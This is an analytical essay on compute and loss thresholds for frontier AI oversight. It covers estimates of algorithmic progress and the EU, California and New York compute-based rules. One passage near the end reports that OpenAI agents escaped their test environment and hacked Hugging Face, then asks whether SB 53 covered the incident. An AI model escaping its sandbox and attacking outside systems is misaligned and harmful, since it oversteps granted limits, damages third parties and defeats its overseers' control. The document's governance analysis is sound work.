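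Ivanov's results suggest that broad changes to the weighting of the text do not make up for the improvements that pretraining loss misses. Ivanov measured loss on three mixes of text (web pages, code and miscellaneous material) and found that the losses correlated strongly. At any given loss, newer models scored higher on Epoch AI's capabilities index, by 6.9 points a year, and changing the mix made little difference. But these were broad categories and a general index of ability, and individual datasets did not always agree so closely. A narrow set of virology texts might still contain information that the wider mixes do not.

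Even if every word of the test text concerns the dangerous skill, loss can change little when a model gets much better at that skill. Loss is an average over all the pieces of a text, and most of them have little to do with whether someone could carry out the procedure it describes. For example, a protocol might have 1,000 pieces, ten of which are decisive, such as a temperature or the name of a strain. A model improves from giving each of the ten correct pieces a probability of 10% to giving each 90%. If the ten are independent, its chance of getting them all right rises from one in ten billion to about 35%. But the average loss falls by only 0.022, which gives a K of about 1.3 for a model starting at a loss of 1.80. Real improvements are unlikely to be so concentrated, but Kaplan and colleagues warned that smooth improvements in loss may hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability".

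A developer could instead fit the baseline curve to scores on tests of the skill itself, which Anthropic's reference to performance on relevant tasks seems to allow. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that effective compute tracks risk only as well as the performance measure used to calculate it, and that capability tests are closer to real-world impact than loss is. But scores on these tests can rise suddenly with compute, which makes a baseline curve hard to fit. If every baseline model scores zero, the developer has no curve for converting a new model's score into an amount of compute. Combining many tests into a "nominal basket of benchmarks", as the paper suggests, might smooth the curve, but the developer would again have to decide how to weight each skill.

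To verify a reported K, an outsider would need the baseline runs, the test text, the weight given to each part of the text, and the assumed floor. Some of this information could reveal how far the company's methods have advanced. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommended against using effective compute in regulation for now and considered it best suited to internal use, where a company has the information to calculate it properly.

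## Estimates of algorithmic progress

Better methods accounted for part of Heron's fourfold increase in effective compute, so how soon a developer reaches a fourfold trigger depends partly on how fast methods improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites published estimates of this improvement that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At those rates, a developer needs between a third and a sixtieth of the training compute it needed a year earlier to reach the same capability. Barnett's concern is that fixed compute limits become less effective as methods improve, but the wide range of estimates also makes it hard to predict when a developer will reach an effective compute trigger.

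Part of the spread comes from thin data. The rest comes from comparing rates that measure different things.

### Two methods and their weaknesses

The simpler method is to pick a level of performance and track the least compute anyone has needed to reach it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition. The compute needed to match AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier, fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year.

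Hernandez and Brown thought this figure might greatly understate progress, because it measures savings on something AI could already do and leaves out the work that first made it possible. Before that work, even an enormous amount of compute might not have been enough. They suggested that efficiency may often improve faster before a capability first appears than afterwards. That would be a problem for safety reviews, which are supposed to happen before a dangerous capability appears.

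The other method is to fit an equation to many models, relating performance to compute and release date. The best-known example is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers 2012 to 2023. It estimated that the compute needed for a given level of predictive performance halved about every eight months, an improvement of 2.8-fold a year, or 22,000-fold over the whole period. According to EA Crux Project's *Algorithms (AI Capabilities)*, the estimate uses more than 200 model evaluations, and the 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 5 to 14 months, or 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. A recalculation with newer data, listed in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, widened the interval to between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

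Anson Ho, who led the 2024 work and wrote the Epoch AI essay, now says the work wrongly assumed that every lab has equally good methods at any given time. The labs with the most compute may also have the best methods, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the two using the equation. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this argument "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

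### The same capability or the same compute?

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got a higher figure of about sixfold a year. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability score for each model. They then assumed that

C = k × ln F + b

where C is capability, F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the model's methods and data. To estimate k, they needed groups of models that differed in compute but not in method. They had enough data for three, all from Meta's Llama series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, they could calculate b for every other model, and among the most capable models of their time it rose by 0.297 a year.

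This result can be expressed as two rates. A developer that kept its training compute constant would gain about 0.3 points of capability a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Reaching the same capability would take about one-sixth as much compute each year as the year before, because e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6. The second rate is the relevant one for an effective compute trigger, since the trigger is a multiple of compute. The first is more useful for estimating how much methods and data contribute to overall progress. The best models gained 0.55 points a year in total, so on these figures methods and data account for slightly more than half of the gain.

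The sixfold estimate is very sensitive to k. The first two Llama families imply fivefold and fourfold a year, but Llama 3.1 implies about twentyfold. Its k is lower, meaning that extra compute improved these models less, so the equation attributes more of the industry's improvement to methods. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Across all three families, the range is from onefold (no progress) to fiftyfold. The gain at constant compute is less uncertain, at 0.1 to 0.5 points a year.

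Ho and colleagues also tracked the models that used the best methods at each point, which were not always the most capable models. For these, they estimated a rate of about ninefold, with a range from threefold to fortyfold.

### Catching up is easier than leading

The sixtyfold estimate comes from Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Scher used an index that averages ten benchmarks. For scores at five-point intervals on the index, Scher identified the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each score with less training compute than any earlier model, then fitted a line to the decline in compute over time. The median slope was a 16-fold reduction per year. The average, with weights Scher chose by judgement, was 57-fold.

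The 45-point score raises that average considerably, because the compute needed to reach it seems to fall 30,000-fold a year. Grok 3 reached this level first, using a great deal of compute, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with much less. As Scher acknowledges, methods did not improve tenfold in that week. Without the 45-point score, the weighted average drops to about 25-fold a year.

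The line stays steep without Grok 3, so that model doesn't fully explain the slope. When a reader objected to the influence of Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, Scher removed both and still got a weighted average of 44-fold, with the median unchanged at 16-fold. The median looks like the safer figure. Scher forecast 20-fold progress for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Scher also checked the result against a single pair of Alibaba models. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to an efficiency gain of about fortyfold a year. However, the newer model reasons at length before answering, so part of its advantage comes from extra inference compute, which Scher's analysis leaves out.

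Even if these numbers are right, they measure what Scher calls catch-up, which is how quickly developers can match an existing capability with less compute. Developers who are catching up have the advantage of knowing that the goal is achievable, and they can use distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. For example, the Epoch AI essay reports that DistilBERT kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute.

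A developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. Distillation can reduce the compute needed for its existing capabilities, but does not by itself produce stronger ones. Catch-up rates therefore show how fast a dangerous capability could spread to developers with less compute. They probably overstate how fast a leading developer's effective compute grows.

### Do bigger models gain more?

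Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where the 22,000-fold improvement in the 2024 paper had come from. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older or simpler version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the innovations reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

The gains also overlapped. The individual gains multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement over an LSTM, the older design, but the actual improvement was 7.9-fold. Gundlach and colleagues then included estimates from other research for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of dividing text into pieces, which they had not tested. This brought the total to only about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

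They attribute most of the difference to two changes that help large models much more than small ones. One is the move from LSTMs to Transformers. The other is a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using most of any increase in compute for larger models, a mistake that wasted more compute at larger scales. In 2022, the Chinchilla study found that model size and data should grow at the same rate.

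Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these effects to the training budgets of 2023. At that scale, the move to Transformers gives a 352-fold gain, the correction 3.7-fold and the smaller innovations 2.6-fold. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year, and the first two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. For a model trained with only 10^16 operations, the gain over the decade might be as little as 20-fold.

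*Algorithmic progress in language models* had looked for such an effect and found almost none. One version of its equation allowed the scaling law's exponents to change over time, but the fitted changes were tiny. On held-out data, that version did about as well as an equation with no algorithmic progress.

This is weak evidence against scale dependence. The training budgets of notable models grew about fourfold a year, so in historical data an improvement that depends on scale looks much like one that depends on the date. Researchers can separate the two effects by training old and new designs across the same range of budgets.

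The experiments have a different weakness, their small size. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and Ho points out that the conclusions about runs of 10^23 operations are based on runs of at most 10^18. The relationship could change between those scales. Ho also notes that models had recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale-dependent methods do. Scale dependence probably accounts for a good part of the historical gain, but nobody has published a measurement of it at the scale of current models.

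If Gundlach and colleagues are right, most past algorithmic progress came from two changes that any recent baseline already includes. The historical average would then be a poor guide to next year's rate, because another change of that size might come next year or not for a decade. Algorithmic progress would also depend on growth in compute, so a developer that stopped training larger models would gain less from better methods.

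Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the effect on companies' own figures is small. A company that measures its progress every few months compares new methods with recent ones at similar scales, so its figures don't include a decade of growing advantages over an LSTM. This is plausible, but Davidson is guessing at how companies measure progress and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

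### Small models, better data and post-training

Other work on small models points to slow progress too. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition, participants train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as they can, using the same data and eight chips. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates from the speedrun's records that the number of operations needed to reach that loss fell about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026. The earlier experiments by Gundlach and colleagues imply almost the same rate for models trained with 10^18 operations. Allowing for better data raises the speedrun estimate to about 2.2-fold a year, although Gundlach had to infer the effect of data from other attempts to reproduce GPT-2.

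Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the effect of data directly. They took a public training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models on different combinations of the two. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because comparing losses is unfair when models are trained on different kinds of text. At 10^19 training operations, six years of improvements in data were worth a 12-fold increase in compute, and improvements in recipes were worth a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains multiply, the combined rate is about 1.9-fold a year.

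Gundlach doubts that data quality explains so much of the improvement. GPT-2's developers trained it on the same text many times and probably chose a poor balance of data and model size, so part of the later improvement came from using data better. A new dataset may also happen to resemble the benchmark. Gundlach finds the case for data quality more convincing on specialised tests, such as advanced mathematics.

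Neither these small-model estimates nor the 2024 paper includes post-training, whereas Ho and colleagues and Scher capture some of it through benchmark scores. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho's best guess for pretraining and post-training together is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. Multiplying the 2024 estimate for pretraining, roughly threefold, by Anthropic's informal threefold for post-training gives about ninefold, which is similar. This adds little support for Ho's estimate because Anthropic gave no reasoning for its figure.

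### Anthropic's account of its own progress

Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms, which let a model reach a higher level with the same compute or less.

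Both are in a far better position to know than any outsider. If "dominated" means that algorithms contributed more than half, Anthropic's methods have improved by a larger factor each year than its training compute. If training compute grew threefold a year, methods would have to improve more than threefold a year. The low estimates from small models could fit Anthropic only if its training compute has grown very slowly.

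Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. Outside estimates of algorithmic progress depend on such figures, so anyone who overestimates the compute used to train recent models will underestimate how much compute better methods have saved.

### When a fourfold trigger would fire

Suppose that a developer's training compute grows threefold a year, while its methods improve by a factor of a each year. Its effective compute then grows by 3 × a each year and quadruples after

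months = 12 × ln 4 ÷ (ln 3 + ln a)

Threefold is a reasonable round number. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that total spending on compute is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic, though that total covers much more than training. Training compute may grow more slowly than spending, so the last column of the table shows what happens if it does not grow at all.

| Estimate | What it measures | Rate per year | Months to fourfold, compute tripling | Months to fourfold, compute constant |
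|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | Small models, same data | 1.6× | 10.6 | 35 |
| Patel and Han | Small models, recipes and data | 1.9× | 9.6 | 26 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1× | 9.0 | Not applicable |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 7.6 | 15 |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models, some post-training | 6× | 5.8 | 9.3 |
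| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI | All training | 10× | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| Scher, median | Catch-up, some post-training | 16× | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Scher, weighted average | Catch-up, some post-training | 60× | 3.2 | 4.1 |

The estimate by Gundlach and colleagues has no entry in the last column because most of the gain they describe comes from growth in compute.

Across Barnett's range, the trigger fires after 7.6 months if algorithmic progress is threefold, 5.8 months if it is sixfold and 3.2 months if it is sixtyfold. A fixed schedule that replaced the trigger might have a review every six months. By the first review, effective compute would have grown by a factor of 3 at threefold progress, so the review would come before the trigger. At sixfold, the factor would be 4.2, and the two would nearly coincide. At sixtyfold, it would be 13, and the review would come almost three months after the trigger.

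### Why outsiders face the wider range

The developer doesn't need to know the annual rate, because it can calculate the increase in effective compute directly from a new model's loss.

Measuring against a baseline curve can still give the wrong answer. The two curves compared in the previous section gave increases of 4.3-fold and 8.6-fold for the same pair of models. If growth is steady and the first curve puts the trigger at 5.8 months, the second puts it at 3.9 months. The gap is about two months, compared with more than four months across Barnett's range. The developer can also fix the date by choosing one curve in advance and keeping to it, though that curve may still be wrong.

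An outsider has to work from release dates, benchmark scores and estimates of training compute. Even choosing the most suitable rate of progress leaves a wide range of possible trigger dates. If the outsider sets aside the sixtyfold estimate because it measures catch-up, and uses the one by Ho and colleagues for the most capable models, their range of onefold to fiftyfold means the trigger could fire after anywhere from 3.3 to 15 months.

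The missing information is mostly about compute, so more public benchmarks would not solve this problem. Scher had to leave out OpenAI's o1, probably the first model at Grok 3's level, because there was no good estimate of its training compute. Ho and colleagues had to use twelve Llama models to estimate the effect of compute on every company's models.

Developers have started to release some of the data that outsiders lack. Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses over time in November 2026, after considering that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". Kaplan then published Anthropic's. These losses show how much better a company's models have become at prediction, but an outsider would still need the company's baseline runs to convert that improvement into a multiple of compute.

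Companies have commercial reasons to keep those runs private. Anthropic gave a similar reason for redacting parts of METR's assessment of its research in October 2026, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

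## Legal thresholds based on training compute

The European Union, California and New York all use a count of training operations as the trigger, set at 10^25 in the EU and 10^26 in the two states. The count ignores training methods, so it doesn't require private baseline runs. The drawback is that models below a fixed threshold can become more capable each year as methods improve.

### What the three laws require

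The EU AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high-impact capabilities", and classes it as a systemic risk. The developer (the "provider" in the Act) must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission asks developers to estimate total training compute before a large pretraining run begins, so notice can arrive months before the model exists.

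The presumption can be wrong in either direction. A developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts most duties on developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks from their frontier models and review it annually. By the time they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They send the state a summary of risks from using their models internally about every three months. The law does not require developers to tell the state that a training run is about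 to cross the threshold.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that it be amended to follow the model of California's SB 53, with the same threshold and revenue test. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as a third state with a law on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

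| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| First notice | Within two weeks of knowing the model will cross | Report by the time of release | Report by the time of release |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | Counted, as in California |
| Who can change the number | The Commission | The Legislature | The Legislature |

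The Commission changes the EU threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) cites this as a model for other regulators, who also need to revise their thresholds quickly. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that the Act has no formula for when to revise. The threshold was still 10^25 in April 2026.

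California's update process is deliberately slower. Its Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the Legislature can change them.

Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, used 3 × 10^25 operations in pretraining. Its developer would have had to notify the Commission before March. Neither American law would apply to it.

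### When does a modifier become a provider?

The Commission's guidelines also cover companies that modify someone else's model. As a rule of thumb, such a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

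A customer would therefore need to use about 10^25 operations to become the provider of a modified Heron. The fine-tuning of Heron in May took only 1.5 × 10^24, yet it raised the model's score on the dangerous-capability evaluation from 22 to 34. A customer who had done the same fine-tuning would have been far below the threshold. The scaffold and the extra inference compute, which raised the score to 55, involved no training. The Commission calls the one-third rule indicative, so it could treat a smaller change as significant, but it would first have to know about the change.

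### Why legislators chose a count of operations

A developer can work out the count from its plans. For the usual kind of language model, the number of operations is roughly

operations = 6 × parameters × pieces of training text

If Heron has 250 billion parameters and its developer plans to train it on 20 trillion pieces of text, the result is 3 × 10^25. (In a mixture of experts, only the parameters in use for each piece count.)

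Regulators can also calculate training compute from hardware records. If the developer rented 20,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and kept them 40% busy, the chips would complete 8 × 10^18 operations a second and finish the run in about 43 days. If the developer's bill covered 90 days, a regulator could ask what the chips did for the rest of the time.

The Commission's guidelines accept either method if the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%. This is a wide margin for a legal threshold, since a reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP could be above 10^25. Such an estimate is still much easier to defend than an effective compute figure, which can double when the developer chooses a different curve.

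In practice, regulators rely on developers' own figures. Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical way to verify them. Cloud companies already keep some of the necessary records, since they log chip-hours and power use for billing. Software that classifies activity on cloud servers has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against a developer trying to hide its training. Cloud records also leave out chips that a developer owns, and no single provider sees the whole run when it is split between several. Chips that securely count their own operations would close some of these gaps. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

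### How the threshold erodes

If methods improve sixfold a year, the central estimate by Ho and colleagues, a capability that took 10^25 operations takes

10^25 ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^23

two years later. After about two years and seven months, it takes less than 10^23. The Commission's guidelines use that figure as a rough minimum for calling a model general-purpose, so a model that would once have counted as a systemic risk could fall outside the Act's rules for general-purpose models altogether.

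If models at the original threshold were harmless, it would not matter that later models could match them with less compute. The EU defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models of the day, and an old capability that now takes little compute is no longer at the frontier. But a dangerous capability remains dangerous however little compute it takes. Barnett therefore argues that a threshold meant to prevent dangerous training has to fall as methods improve, and that this approach would probably become unworkable if a single consumer chip were enough for such training.

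Developers have been training larger models, so more models exceed any fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to either handle many models or raise their thresholds over time. Ansari cites a similar recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26.

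Some researchers want a higher compute threshold because too many models will cross the current one, while others want a lower threshold because dangerous models may fall below it. Both problems can occur together, since a large but mediocre model can trigger a review while a smaller, more capable one does not.

### Anthropic's disclosure

Anthropic provided the best evidence so far of how compute thresholds work at the frontier on 4 December 2026, when Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 training operations. These included some that advanced the frontier, and many used considerably fewer operations. The figure includes post-training, according to a clarification by McCandlish that backslashN cites, so it covers the same stages as California's count.

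Public estimates had typically been too high. Vladimir_Nesov had guessed that one family of Claude models used about 3 × 10^26 operations, but revised the assumptions behind that guess in the comments on backslashN's post. Such estimates were difficult partly because chips perform more operations per second when they use less precise numbers, and outsiders do not know which format a developer chose. Forecasts such as Kumar and Manning's may therefore count too many models. The size of any overcount is unclear because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors.

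California's SB 53 requires release reports, a safety framework and incident reporting for frontier models, which it defines solely by whether their training compute exceeds 10^26 operations. Most Claude models of 2026 are therefore outside all three duties. Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer, since "most" implies that at least one model exceeded the threshold, and Vladimir_Nesov thinks the disclosure is consistent with its largest models doing so. The company would then have legal duties for its largest models but not for the others, even if a smaller one advanced the frontier.

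GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policy. California has no right to that evidence for a model below the threshold, which undermines the law's purpose, although Anthropic publishes much of it voluntarily. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the California and EU rules, uses the legal definitions but notes that the company's broader, voluntary Preparedness Framework does not depend on them. These voluntary policies reduce the gap, but either company can change its policy at any time.

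The EU presumption still covers a model trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A Claude model would fall outside it only if its training compute were less than a tenth of California's threshold, and Anthropic has not said whether this was true of any model. If the Commission had followed the advice to raise its threshold to 10^26, most of the year's Claude models would have fallen below the EU threshold too.

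According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss some capable models. Since June, the company has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors and considers that reasonable. The recommendation is more credible because it would subject Anthropic to duties that it currently avoids.

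McCandlish also said that reliance on the compute threshold had kept an incident at Hugging Face outside the rules. OpenAI agents had broken out of their test environment and hacked the platform. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported the state's position that the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, but this might refer to the law's definition of a critical safety incident rather than to compute. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Other incidents qualify if they cause harm on a catastrophic scale, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A hack that injured nobody could fall outside this definition whatever the model's size, so lowering the compute threshold might not have made the incident reportable.

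California had begun to reconsider its approach before Anthropic's disclosure. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations for state-set baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow, with independent testing during training, development and deployment. The announcement did not propose a new compute threshold, but if the Legislature adopts standards that apply to every company, the existing one will matter less.

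### Is compute good enough as a first filter?

Researchers had argued over this in 2024, before either state passed its law. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, called the thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Better data, fine-tuning, distillation and extra inference compute can all improve a model without adding much training compute.

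Hooker gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which outperformed the much larger Falcon 180B. Meta trained the smaller model on more text, so the gap in compute is smaller than the gap in size. By the formula above, Llama 3 8B still used only about a fifth as many operations (7 × 10^23 against 4 × 10^24). Both figures are below the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds, so the example shows that ranking models by compute can be wrong, but not that a dangerous model has escaped a legal threshold.

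In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler argued that regulators should use training compute to identify models that might be dangerous, then require notification, tests and risk assessments. They wanted the results of that review, not the compute figure, to help determine which safeguards a model needs. They did not claim that compute measures risk precisely, but favored it for initial screening because a regulator can know it before training and check it from outside, and because a compute threshold exempts small developers who cannot afford large runs.

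Like Hooker, Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures. They disagree with Hooker over whether a rough measure is good enough for the first step. Many false alarms are acceptable in a filter if the next step takes little effort, but a model that the filter misses gets no further scrutiny. Anthropic's disclosure supports Hooker on California's threshold, because the filter missed models that the state most wanted to examine. It does not show that 10^25 is too high. Heim and Koessler's case also assumed regular updates, and California's first official recommendation is only now coming due.

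### Distillation and reuse

Distillation is a direct way to produce a capable model that falls below a compute threshold. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 2 × 10^26 operations, then uses it to teach a smaller one that takes 5 × 10^25. Under California's SB 53, the large model is a frontier model, but the smaller one apparently is not, even if it is almost as capable. The law counts the compute used for a model's original training run and later modifications, and does not mention the compute used to train a teacher model.

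The EU's rules are slightly broader. A recital to the AI Act, which guides its interpretation, counts synthetic data generation toward training compute, so the operations the teacher uses to generate training data should be added, though they make little difference. If a teacher with a trillion parameters generates a trillion tokens, at about two operations per parameter for each token, the total rises by 2 × 10^24 operations, which is 4% of the smaller model's training compute and 1% of the teacher's.

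Reusing an existing model creates another gap. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25 of further training. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which seems to make the result a frontier model under California's SB 53. On a plain reading, though, neither company has any duties for it, because the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold themselves.

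### Proposed remedies

The first version of the RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, explicitly covered any model distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the new model cost more than $5 million. This rule accounts for capabilities that a student model gains from its teacher, but only when the teacher is itself above the threshold. It would also be hard to enforce against a developer who had secretly trained on a competitor's outputs.

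Lowering the threshold is simpler. If training methods become six times more efficient each year, a cut from 10^26 to 10^25 operations offsets a little over 15 months of progress. Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September 2025, so a cut in January 2027 would roughly restore the threshold's original reach, though further progress would erode it again.

Several proposals would adjust the threshold automatically or on a schedule. Hooker suggested setting it relative to other recent models. Kumar and Manning tested a similar rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, and their median forecast was a steady 14 to 16 newly covered models a year through 2028. This keeps the workload manageable. However, a single enormous run would raise the threshold for everyone and exempt other models from review without making them safer. Regulators would also need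 to know the size of the largest run, and most developers keep the size of their runs secret.

Al Ramiah and colleagues instead propose that an expert panel lower the threshold whenever a model reaches a given score on broad capability tests with less compute than before. That addresses erosion more directly, but the panel would need accurate compute figures for the models it compares. If it had relied on public estimates for Claude in 2026, it would have set the threshold too high.

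The remaining option is to use several criteria instead of a single number. McCandlish wants regulators to consider a model's actual capabilities and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of a training run. The EU can already designate a model below its threshold based on capability, reach and other criteria. But developers do not have to notify the Commission before training a model below the threshold, so the Commission needs some other sign that the model is unusually capable if it is to use this power in time.

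## Prediction loss, benchmark indices and task length as measures of capability

A general measure of capability might give the European Commission the indication it needs to act on a model below its compute threshold. It could also replace effective compute, which companies once used to trigger reviews. The main candidates are prediction loss, an index that combines many benchmarks, and the length of the tasks a model can complete.

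### OpenAI's case for prediction loss

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 and suggested using such figures to slow development when necessary. As Kaplan describes the proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each developer would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. Because lower loss is better, a limit on loss is a minimum.

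OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. A review threshold set 0.05 below the current loss would be reached in less than four months at the new rate, compared with more than two years at the old one.

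A review triggered by loss therefore comes sooner when pretraining speeds up, which is one requirement of a good trigger. Like effective compute, loss also reflects better pretraining methods and is available before the model is finished. Mowshowitz quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity as Tenobrus, who prefers loss to compute alone because much of the acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

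The published figures have weaknesses, some of which OpenAI admits. Its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. One possible cause is that the test text is all code, and recent models train more heavily on code. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) cites the share of code in the training mix as one of the unglamorous choices that still improve pretraining. If OpenAI raised that share in early 2026, its loss on code would have fallen faster than its loss on other text. Ivanov found that the choice of text made little difference, which is somewhat reassuring, but that finding comes from other companies' models.

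GPT-4o also divides text into pieces differently from GPT-4, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures may not correct for this. If GPT-4o's pieces are longer, the change could have hidden some of its improvement over GPT-4.

Better test data would not help anyone choose the limit. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked in response to OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A developer can forecast when its model's loss will reach 0.75 without knowing what the model will be able to do then.

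### Anthropic's objections

Kaplan welcomed the disclosure and calls loss "an excellent research tool", but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, summarises them: loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the loss figure, and a limit would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

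There is strong evidence that prediction loss is an unreliable measure of capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Loss can also rank models in the wrong order. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but a lower index score (137 against 149). If developers reviewed only models with a loss below 0.89, they would review GPT-4.5 but not the more capable o3.

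Mowshowitz points out that the prediction loss of OpenAI's models barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, with GPT-4.5 the main exception. Nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning models, so a review trigger based on loss would have missed most of it.

Ivanov's results give a rough idea of how much progress would continue under a limit. Among open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss improved 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds elsewhere, freezing loss would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, particularly if a limit means developers can improve their models only through post-training and inference compute.

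In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinite loss but can be arbitrarily capable. A developer could shift the figure more subtly by making its base model give one token in every hundred a ten-thousandth of the probability it would otherwise assign. The average loss would rise by 0.09, which is more than OpenAI's loss fell between late 2022 and the end of 2025. Post-training could then restore the missing ability.

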